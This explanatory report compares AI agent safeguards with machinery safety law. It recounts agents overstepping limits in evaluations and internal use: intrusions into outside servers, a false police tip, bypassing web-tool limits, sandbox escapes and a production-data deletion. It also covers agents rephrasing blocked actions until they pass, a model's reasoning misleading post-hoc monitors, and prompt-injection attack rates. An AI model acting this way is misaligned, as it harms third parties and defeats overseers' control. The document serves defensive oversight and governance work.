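Anthropic wants the limits in the prompt phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim turns out to be false, the model may conclude that whatever it has reached can't be real. The same advice applies to deployed agents, so an operator should make sure a statement like "this is only a test database" is true before putting it in a prompt.

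AISI ended its tests and declared an incident. As the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, one possible contributing factor AISI listed was that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. AISI no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests, and it has been building live monitoring to block harmful actions before they reach outside systems. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

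OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was conducting a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report. It also announced a white paper with Irregular on containing and securing models during tests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for more, including $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OODA Loop mentions that OpenAI delayed its Astra model but argues that the company still doesn't understand the problem.

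### A false police tip and the 72 days before anyone noticed

In October, Anthropic published another review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covered its internal use of Claude as well as its evaluations. The review groups the cases into four kinds: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting data that required a fee or an access token, and evading limits on Claude's web-reading tool. Some cases involved the websites of US government agencies, and Anthropic notified all of those agencies. Anthropic considers the cases much less severe than the earlier intrusions and reports minimal real-world impact.

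In one case, Claude submitted a false tip to the police on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. Until then, nobody at the company could tell the police that the tip was false, and officers could have spent time on it or questioned somebody because of it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

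The other delays ranged from days to months:

| Event | When it happened | When the tester found it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests | From 25 July | 28 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July |
| Intrusion by Opus 4.6 | January | August |

Anthropic had transcripts of its four intrusions all along. A record that nobody reads can help explain an incident later, but it can't limit the damage during it. Each intrusion's run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching live would have had hours to intervene. The police tip took a single action, so only a block or an approval prompt could have stopped it, though an alert for every form sent to an outside website might have let someone withdraw the tip the same day.

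No person can read everything an agent does, but software can narrow down what needs review. Anthropic first scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. A small company could do something similar every day, using fixed rules to pick out refused actions, unfamiliar addresses, outgoing messages and changes to permissions for a person to read.

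The reviewer should judge actions separately from the agent's account of them. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitors to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Auto mode's classifier avoids this failure because it never receives the agent's explanations.

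### Isolation and visibility

Stronger isolation can make an agent harder to watch. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which checks the programs running on each computer for signs of an attack. This software can't inspect the activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears from outside as one closed program. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

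Commands are easier to monitor in an operating-system sandbox than in a virtual machine, because they run as ordinary programs on the host, but the isolation is weaker. A company could instead keep the agent in a virtual machine and run monitoring software inside it. This would capture much more activity than monitoring from outside, but an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine could switch the software off.

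Monitoring the boundary is usually a better compromise. A proxy can record every connection, and the host can record every change to the shared folder. Cowork's loop now runs outside the virtual machine, so software there could also record each command before it enters the machine. These records won't show everything a script does while it runs. But damage to the user's files or to other people's systems has to cross the boundary, so an operator most needs a record there.

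### Which logs to keep, and where

Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, recommends tamper-resistant logs of an agent's actions, identity changes and tool use. In practice, an operator would want to record:

- every tool call, with its full text, its result, the time and the version of the model
- every action that the sandbox, the proxy or a reviewer refused
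- every outgoing connection and how much data it carried
- every credential that the agent received or used
- every approval, including who gave it and what the prompt showed them
- every change to the agent's tools, permissions or settings

Software outside the sandbox should write these logs to an account whose credentials the agent never holds. The account should accept new entries but refuse changes and deletions. This protects the logs from accidents as well as concealment, since an agent clearing disk space might delete a log file just because it is large. Records kept by other companies, such as GitHub or a cloud provider, are a useful check because neither the agent nor its operator controls them.

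A list of tool calls may not be enough to recognise an attack. Anthropic points out that if an attacker plants an instruction that makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. An investigator also needs to know what the agent read just before making the request. Logging that material creates more copies of customers' data and any passwords the agent came across, so the logs need tight access controls.

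They also need to last. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it could not have found the January intrusion in August.

Outsiders may want to read the records too. On 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar complained to Anthropic that it had not released the logs he had requested or told him how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised container (Casar, 2026). A week later, Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. The company has given METR much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

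## What machinery law, AI law and official guidance require

In a factory, guards and lockouts are legal duties. Lawmakers divide those duties between the company that makes a machine and the company that uses it, and have had decades to work out how. Most AI agents have no equivalent legal duties attached to them. The EU's AI Act covers a few agents, though most of its relevant rules don't apply yet. The rest are covered only by official guidance and the general law of contracts, negligence and data protection.

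### How machinery law divides the duties

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), as published by the Council of the European Union, most of the manufacturer's duties come before the machine is first switched on. The manufacturer assesses the risks and builds in safeguards to meet a long list of safety requirements. It then checks that the machine conforms or, for some riskier kinds, has an outside body check. It also signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and supplies instructions. If the machine is later found not to conform, the manufacturer must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the national authorities if it is dangerous.

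Some of these safety requirements are stricter than the usual practice with agents. If part of an interlock is missing or fails, the machine must not start, or must stop if it is already running. By default, Claude Code still runs commands when its sandbox can't start. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop any connected equipment that would be dangerous if left running. For an agent, that would include jobs it has started on other computers. The regulation also requires emergency stops to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them".

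A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer, and a company that modifies a machine in a way that affects its safety can too. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a business that connected another company's model to its live database might take on the manufacturer's duties as well as the user's.

The regulation leaves it to member states to protect workers who use the machine. A separate EU directive on work equipment (2009/104/EC) sets minimum requirements, including maintaining the equipment throughout its working life and training the people who use it.

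US workplace rules put more of the burden on the employer. The federal rule on machine guarding (29 CFR 1910.212) requires employers to protect workers from hazards such as rotating parts and flying chips, so an employer who buys an unguarded press has to guard it. The lockout/tagout rule (29 CFR 1910.147) requires written procedures, training and an inspection of each procedure at least once a year. The main legal risk for makers of unsafe machines is being sued by people the machines injure.

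Dividing the duties between the maker and the customer makes sense because they know different things. For example, the maker of a coding agent can build a sandbox and choose safe defaults, but only the customer knows which of its databases is live.

### Whether the Machinery Regulation covers an agent

An agent that writes code or answers email is outside the Machinery Regulation, which defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves. Software can still be covered as a safety component, which is a physical or digital part, sold separately, that performs a safety function and whose failure would endanger people. An agent sold to stop a robot arm when somebody walks too close could qualify. An agent that only schedules the robot's work would not, but a manufacturer that built it into the robot would have to consider it when assessing the whole machine.

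The regulation is stricter about safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". They are among six categories that need an outside assessment, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Lawmakers reasoned that such systems depend on data, are hard to inspect, act autonomously and connect to other systems, which could make harm more likely or more severe. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from the European farm-machinery industry association CEMA, adds that the maker's risk assessment must cover how a self-evolving machine will behave after it is sold. Data about each decision by safety software must also be stored.

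A large language model may not be "self-evolving", because its developer usually finishes training it before release and it doesn't learn from use in the way the phrase suggests. But an agent with a memory can behave differently a month after the assessment. The regulation exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions, but that doesn't describe an agent well either.

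The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, changed the date from 14 January. A paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that the older Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) remains in force until the new regulation applies.

AI in machinery was also due to come under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amends the AI Act and related laws, removed most of that overlap. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers will, in principle, no longer need two separate assessments.

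industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, objects to moving machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules, which it argues offered the strongest protection. It says the move "is not a technical adjustment". A commentary on the amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, argues that the protection has moved rather than disappeared. Nobody can settle this until the Commission has written the new requirements, though the amendments oblige it to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

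### The human-oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the closest thing in AI law to a rule about guards and stop buttons. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
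- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, and ignore, override or reverse it
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because an agent stopped halfway through a refund has not halted in a safe state.

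The warning about over-reliance is harder to build into a system's design. Someone can know about automation bias and still approve a dangerous command, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did. Article 26 helps a little, because it requires the deployer (the organisation using the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every action.

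These duties cover only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where product law requires an outside assessment. The second is AI for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and the operation of critical infrastructure. Writing software isn't on the list, so Article 14 probably doesn't cover an ordinary coding agent, but it probably does cover an agent that ranks job applicants, even if both run on the same model. A company that puts a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use can legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

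Infrastructure is harder to classify. For power, water and critical digital systems, the Annex III entry covers AI used as a safety component, a term the Omnibus narrowed. The Omnibus's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text) exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as automation or convenience. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. An agent that adjusts a waterworks' pumps to save electricity might fit both the exclusion and the definition. Recitals can't override the articles of an EU law, so the agent's operator would be unwise to rely on the exclusion.

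The Omnibus also delayed these duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July, less than a week before the deadline. Article 14 now applies to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Agents' makers often replace the underlying model, which could end the exemption if regulators count it as a significant design change.

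The Omnibus mentions agentic AI by name in a list of codes for the kinds of system an assessment body is competent to check, but the list imposes no duties on a company that runs an agent.

### What the official guidance recommends

Official guidance covers far more agents than the AI Act, but it is voluntary. The most detailed guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) dates its publication to 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion.

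The six agencies recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, with credentials that expire when the job is done. They say an agent should never be able to change its own privileges. They also recommend checking permissions at each request, because an approval given at start-up may be out of date by the time the agent uses it. In one of their examples, a company gives an agent broad write access so it can install software updates. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both.

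The agencies would require human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Requests to delete logs should wait for human review. The agencies also recommend separating high-risk agents from one another and from the rest of the network, and denying them write access to logs.

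Most of the guidance agrees with what Anthropic, Microsoft and others learned from their own failures. It goes much further in recommending that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already ignore this recommendation. The guidance seems to have been written with that in mind, because it also describes how to approve high-stakes actions by requiring several agents and a person to agree. It also lists network egress among the actions that call for a human checkpoint. Taken literally, that could mean a prompt for every new connection, which would risk approval fatigue. An allowlist with approval for exceptions would be a more workable reading.

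A shorter notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed on 24 July. It recommends explicit limits on what agents may plan and do, live monitoring, and ways to interrupt or halt them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents inside companies. Each agent would have an identity that access systems can distinguish from a person's, linked to the user who delegated the authority. Logs would then show which agent acted and on whose behalf. This would prevent the kind of confusion that arose on Malhotra's cluster, where every deletion appeared to be his own.

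In the NIST draft paper, Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions, including how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. That is a fair question, and the six agencies' advice to grant the minimum doesn't answer it. Booth and colleagues also ask how to tie a person's approval to the agent's action, but they say little about isolation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

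None of these documents is law, and the six-agency guidance carries a disclaimer that it isn't legal advice. It could still matter in court, where a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care might ask why the company ignored published government advice. Customers and insurers can also make the advice binding by writing it into contracts.

### When a company's agent deletes a customer's data

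Suppose a small company runs booking software for car-rental firms. An employee asks a coding agent to fix a fault in the test system, and the agent deletes one rental firm's live bookings. The newest usable backup is a month old. One business trained the model, and another built the coding product around it.

| Party | What it might answer for | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A defective model, or misleading claims about its safety | Whether a rare harmful action counts as a defect |
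| Product maker | Unsafe default settings, a faulty sandbox or poor warnings | How much liability its terms of service can exclude |
| Software company | Breach of contract, careless access or backups, data-protection failures | What reasonable care with an agent involves |
| Employee | Breaking company rules | Whether clicking "approve" amounts to fault |

The rental firm would normally turn first to the software company, because the two have a contract. The contract may require the company to keep the data safe, but it may also cap the damages. Blaming the agent is unlikely to help, since an agent isn't a legal person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a fare. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The case was a small claim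 about bad advice and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning applies easily to a deletion.

If the bookings contain personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies, and it treats accidental loss as a data breach. The software company must tell the rental firm without undue delay. The rental firm must then notify the regulator, normally within 72 hours, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

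The software company might try to recover its losses from the product maker. The outcome would depend largely on the terms of service, which commonly exclude or limit such claims, and on what each side disregarded. The maker has a good defense if the sandbox was on by default and the employee turned it off, but a much weaker one if the sandbox silently failed to start. A machine maker is in a weaker position, because the Machinery Regulation requires a machine to be safe under any use the maker could reasonably foresee. No comparable safety law covers an ordinary coding agent.

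The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) only partly fills the gap. It covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts the destruction of data as damage. Claimants need not prove that the maker was careless, and a model developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component. But only individuals can claim, and only for data they don't use professionally. The rental firm would therefore have no claim, though someone whose family photographs an agent deleted might.

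The rental firm would therefore need another legal basis for a claim against the model developer, with which it has no contract. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove. In the US, courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. A court would also have to decide what makes a model defective. Developers publish figures showing that their models sometimes take harmful actions, which a developer and a buyer could each use to argue that the other knew the risk.

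The employee is the least likely to pay, because employers are generally liable for what their staff do in the course of their work. An employee who broke company policy by switching off the safeguards could still face discipline. One who approved a prompt has a reasonable defence if it didn't show which database the command would delete.

Each of these claims depends on working out what happened. The six agencies warn that when several agents share a task, their logs can be too fragmented to show which decision caused an error. They advise companies to decide in advance who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. That settles who within the company must act, but it can't take away the customer's right to sue.

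### Incident reports in California and New York

The deletion would probably not trigger California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, the two best-known US laws on reporting AI incidents, because both are aimed at the developers of the most powerful models rather than the businesses that use them.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models, with fines only for those earning over $500 million a year | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year |
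| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

The New York figures come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California also has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers loss of control of a model, or theft of the model itself, but only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. July's intrusion at Hugging Face was serious but doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

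New York's shorter deadline may make less difference than it seems, because neither deadline starts running until the developer knows about the incident. Anthropic found out in August about an intrusion from January, so even a 72-hour rule would have given the authorities no warning for those seven months.

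## Where the comparison with machinery fails

Safety engineers can write fixed rules for presses partly because presses are predictable. A press doesn't react to its guard, and it can hurt only people who are near it. It still does its job with the guard on, and next year it will behave much as it does today. None of this is reliably true of an AI agent, though some of the differences matter less than they first seem.

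### Looking for another way

A press stays off once an interlock stops it, but an agent usually tries something else when a check blocks it. Its makers want it to, because otherwise every refusal would end the job. Anthropic describes auto mode as blocking risky actions while Claude "looks for another route". The new route is often safer, but not always. In one case inside the company, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user for a decision.

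An agent may also get past its own refusals. Bellay and colleagues describe how an agent that keeps reading its own text might at first reject a forbidden action, then keep rephrasing it until one version no longer looks forbidden.

Machine designers can reply that they have always had to plan for workers who look for a way round the guard. They choose switches that are hard to bypass and put them out of reach, and the same approach suits agents. If anything, an agent's persistence strengthens the case for a barrier, since a warning would be even less effective against an agent than against a worker.

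The reply is sound, but an agent's barrier has to be much better than a machine's guard. A worker has only a few switches to defeat and usually does it to save time. An agent with a command line can try an enormous number of commands, all night if necessary, and may know the software better than the person who set up the sandbox. Unlike a press, it can also escape through a flaw that nobody knew about, as OpenAI's models did in July.

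### Authority and meaning

A machine's ability to injure someone depends on energy and distance, so engineers can calculate where people will be safe. If somebody walks towards a saw at 1.6 metres a second and the blade takes half a second to stop, the light beam that triggers the stop must be at least 0.8 metres from the blade, plus a margin for reaching arms.

No such calculation works for an agent. The harm it can do depends on what other systems let it do, and it can delete a database on another continent as easily as one in the next room. The harm also depends on what an action does in its particular setting. Anthropic points out that uploading code to a repository can be routine or a leak, depending on who can read the repository. Bellay and colleagues give a deliberately absurd example, in which an agent uses a function labelled "deliver pizza" that actually fires a cannon.

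An agent's authority is at least somewhat like a machine's energy, because an operator can cut it off at the source by disabling a credential. Software can also check some kinds of meaning if somebody first turns them into facts it can look up. For example, auto mode now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted before allowing it. But software can't look up whether an email offers a customer a discount that the company never intended to give, and a factory fence doesn't have to do any comparable check.

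### The mailbox objection

A press with a good guard can still do its job, but isolating an agent can take away the access that makes it useful. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

*Agents Are Powertools*, an essay by AI Village, a community interested in AI security, takes this objection further. It discusses OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. The essay predicts that people will give OpenClaw full access to their email and expect it not to delete any, but won't tell it so, because they would never need to tell another person. A sandbox protects the computer from the agent's mistakes, but it can't protect a mailbox that the user has asked the agent to manage.

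The essay concludes that agents are power tools and that people should be trained to use them. Setting up an agent used to take enough technical work to keep most beginners away. Now anyone can automate a task, and in the essay's words, "many are losing fingers".

A sandbox can block some attacks on an AI agent and still let others through. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents. One of these, NemoClaw, runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox with network rules. It withstood attempts to overwrite the agent's program files, steal credentials and fetch arbitrary web pages. But like the other three agents, it sent messages to people it had no permission to contact. An attack counted as successful if it worked once in up to three tries, so the results show which attacks can work, not how often they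 do.

The best reply to AI Village is that an operator can set limits inside the mailbox too. Suppose the agent can read and label messages, write drafts and move mail to the trash, but can't send anything or empty the trash. If it throws away 3,000 messages overnight, the user can restore them in the morning, and the user can catch a terrible draft before it is sent.

Wu and colleagues give some idea of how much an undo function can help. In their 102 tests with secretly harmful tools, the agent using YoloFS undid at least one change in 66 runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm. Of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. Undoing doesn't explain the whole difference, because an agent has to notice damage before it can reverse it, and it may have noticed only the more obvious cases.

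These limits address only part of AI Village's objection. An agent that can only read mail can still tell its user that nothing is urgent when a legal deadline is about to pass. And someone who receives 60 drafts a day will soon approve them without reading them.

Training people also has limits. The essay's author learned to use power tools from the head of a community workshop, who was missing most of a finger and half a thumb and was still in bandages from an accident a few weeks earlier. The author also concedes that even experts have trouble securing agents. Pirch and colleagues argue that security shouldn't depend on expertise and that systems should be secure by default. ISO 12100 likewise puts training after design and guards. AI Village is right that a sandbox is the wrong barrier for a mailbox, but the next thing to try is narrower access to the mailbox, with training for whatever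 danger is left.

### Hazards that change

An engineer can list the hazards of a press, and the list stays fairly accurate until a part wears out or someone modifies the machine. An agent can become more dangerous without anyone modifying it, because OpenClaw and similar agents can install "skills", which are written instructions for new kinds of task, sometimes with programs attached. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill can produce different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the prompt. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

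Changing one setting can greatly affect how often an agent confirms something harmful. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screens, using tasks in which they could confirm a harmful item. One model did so in 319 of 450 runs (71%) with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and in 78 of 445 (about 18%) with reasoning set to high.

Bellay and colleagues explain that AI agents trouble safety engineers because engineers rely on small changes in input producing small changes in output. If a beam holds 100 kilograms and 200 kilograms, it will almost certainly hold 150. But if an agent responds safely to "remove the old files" and "remove the unused files", engineers can be much less sure that it will respond safely to "remove the stale files".

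However, the worst damage an agent can do changes much less than its behaviour. The possible damage depends mainly on the agent's credentials, tools and network access, which stay the same until a person changes them, as long as the agent can't. An operator may have no idea what the next model will try and still know that it has no access to the live database. The instability therefore makes estimates of how likely an accident is unreliable, but the list of possible damage stays largely the same.

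Operators can repeat their tests when they change a model or a tool, much as a factory reassesses a modified press, but they can't repeat them for every document an agent reads. An agent might read 200 web pages in an afternoon, and any of them could contain a prompt injection.

### What the failure figures mean

Machine safety also has a scale for how dependable a safeguard is. IEC 61508, an international standard for automatic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that is seldom needed, the level depends on the probability that the function fails when needed. SIL 1, the lowest, requires a probability below 1 in 10, and the limit is ten times lower at each higher level.

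To meet SIL 1, a safeguard would have to reduce the number of dangerous commands by a factor of more than 10, which means missing fewer than 10% of them. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% in the company's experiment, so it would fall just short. The human testers missed 86%, which is a reduction by a factor of less than 1.2.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects much more of people in industrial plants. Its *Control systems* typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action 1 time in 10. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, this might improve to 1 in 100. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm that relies on an operator as a low-integrity safeguard if it reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. A company that claims a larger reduction has to manage the whole arrangement as a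 formal safety system.

The testers probably did so much worse because an approval prompt is a poor alarm. Under HSE's guidance, safety alarms should stand out from all others, and each should have a simple, fixed written response. An approval prompt looks like the harmless ones before it, and the person has to work out the right response each time.

The 1-in-10 limit is also too generous for a busy agent, because it applies only to a function needed no more than once a year. For functions needed more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. If an agent attempts 20 dangerous commands a year and the classifier misses 11% of them, about 2.2 get through. That is about one every 4,000 hours, or 25 times the limit. To meet the limit, the classifier could miss no more than about 0.4% of the commands.

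Even this comparison is loose, because the standard's figures describe a different kind of failure. Ladkin (2018) quotes the definitions in *Systematic and random error in systems*. A random hardware failure happens when a part degrades. Every other failure is systematic, meaning it has a definite cause, such as a mistake in the specification or the software, and will normally recur until someone changes the design or the procedure. According to the standard, engineers can predict the rate of random failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic ones.

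Suppose a shutdown valve jams about once in 50 years and nobody can tell until the next test. If it is tested every year, a jam lasts six months on average, so the chance that the valve is jammed in an emergency is about 1%. Monthly tests cut this to less than 0.1%. But testing a classifier more often doesn't make it less likely to mistake a vague remark for consent, because that fault is there from the first day and doesn't build up between tests.

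People can also provoke a systematic failure. The standard notes that simulating the cause will induce the failure, which is roughly what an attacker does. An attacker who finds wording that fools a classifier can use it again, but can't make a valve jam this way.

An agent's output varies from run to run, so its errors can look random, but they don't come from worn parts. The measured rate depends heavily on which dangerous actions somebody chose to test, as the results for auto mode's classifier show:

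| Dangerous actions in the test | Share the classifier missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| The commands shown to the paid testers | 11% |
| Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Unsafe actions from deliberately ambiguous requests | 70% |

The tests used different versions of the classifier, but that can't explain most of the spread. Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, found a 12% miss rate before Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. The 7% miss rate would qualify for SIL 1, but the 70% rate is far too high, so quoting a single level for the classifier would be misleading.

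Engineers can still use the layout of a safety system without its failure figures. *Functional-Safety Framing*, the documentation for the agent platform ANNIE, describes a design in which the language model proposes an action and a separate checker with fixed rules must approve it. ANNIE has no safety certification or published failure figures. The documentation states that it is not claiming agents are machines, only that both fields have to make an unreliable component safe to use.

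The layout works only if no single cause can defeat both parts. HSE recommends using different technology for each protective system, along with separate power supplies and maintenance. By this standard, a second language model is a weak choice of reviewer, because a sentence that misleads the agent may mislead the reviewer too.

### Genies, insiders and operating systems

Other comparisons highlight different dangers. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan compare an agent to a genie that grants a wish exactly as worded, leaving the wisher to regret it. In one of their examples, an agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. In another, an insurer tells an agent to clear a backlog of claims, and the agent denies them all.

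Schneier and Raghavan propose measuring this gap with a "genie coefficient", which would record how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant, whereas benchmarks often record only whether the agent finished. It would help people choose between agents, but somebody would have to write down what the person meant, which Schneier and Raghavan argue nobody can do completely. An agent with a good score could also still delete something it shouldn't.

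The genie comparison explains overeager actions better than the machinery comparison, because a saw doesn't interpret requests. But Schneier and Raghavan go too far in attributing the problem to a lack of understanding. *SEAM* also showed models the agent's view of each harmful task and asked whether to stop or proceed. The model with high reasoning answered "stop" for 433 of the 445 tasks, but as an agent it took the harmful step in 69 of them. In those 69 cases, the model went ahead even though it could recognise that it should stop.

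Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, prefers to compare a model to a company insider. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) argues that any capable person with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, whether or not they mean harm. Companies already know how to limit the damage by giving each person an identity, restricting their privileges and logging what they do. Nadella adds that no model should verify its own work, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Using one model to watch another can help, but he warns that it can also produce "nested black boxes".

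This comparison is the easiest for a company to act on, because it already has people and software for managing staff access. Microsoft sells such software, so it has an interest in recommending the comparison. The weakness, as with treating agents as colleagues, is that an agent isn't accountable for what it does. Most employees also couldn't delete 48,000 files before a colleague noticed. A company that gives an agent the same access as a trusted employee therefore gives it too much.

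Pirch and colleagues compare the language model to an untrusted user of a computer. The software around the model is like the kernel, and tools are like the system calls a user makes to request things from it. A kernel enforces file permissions whether the user is honest, careless or under an attacker's influence, and agent software should do the same. For example, it should block a weather tool from reading private email, because the tool doesn't need that access.

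Their results suggest that this approach works where developers apply it. All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, but only seven succeeded against IronClaw, a similar agent designed mainly for security, partly because IronClaw has fewer features to attack.

The comparison fails inside the prompt, where all of an agent's tools put their results and one tool's output can influence the next tool call. An operating system, by contrast, gives each program its own memory. A processor can also refuse to execute memory marked as data, but a prompt has no dependable equivalent. Pirch and colleagues suggest running each skill with a fresh prompt that contains only what it needs, but none of the four agents did this.

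| Comparison | The danger it highlights | The safeguard it suggests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Harm to whatever is within reach | Guards, interlocks, stops and tests | The agent may look for a way round |
| Genie | A result the user asked for but didn't want | Clearer requests, and measuring the gap | Instructions from an attacker |
| Insider | Mistakes or compromise by someone with access | Limited privileges, logs and independent checks | An agent has no job to lose |
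| Operating-system process | Untrusted software exceeding its permissions | Least privilege, enforced by the kernel | Data and instructions mix in the prompt |

At PocketOS, the insider and operating-system comparisons would both have pointed to the token's excessive permissions. The machine comparison would have suggested a delay before deletion, and the genie comparison would have suggested a clearer statement of what "fix this" did and didn't allow. A narrower token or a delay would have worked regardless of what the agent understood. A clearer statement might have worked too, but the agent already had instructions not to run destructive commands.

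### Training the model or containing it

None of these safeguards changes the model itself, and there is a good case for putting more of the effort into training it. A barrier has to let the agent do its job, so how well the agent behaves within those limits depends on its own judgement. Only a well-trained model will notice that an email is cruel, that a report is misleading or that a permitted refund is going to the wrong person. Microsoft relies partly on this idea in its draft code of conduct, where it asks models to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

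There is also some evidence that training works. In prompt-injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models with no added safeguards. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.03% without safeguards and 5.83% with its automatic reviewer switched on. The more resistant models therefore did better without safeguards than the less resistant one did with a reviewer.

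That comparison comes from one of the two competitors. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. Even so, the difference between 0.09% and 19.03% is too large to dismiss. It also counts against Pirch and colleagues' prediction that making language models resistant to manipulation seems infeasible for the foreseeable future.

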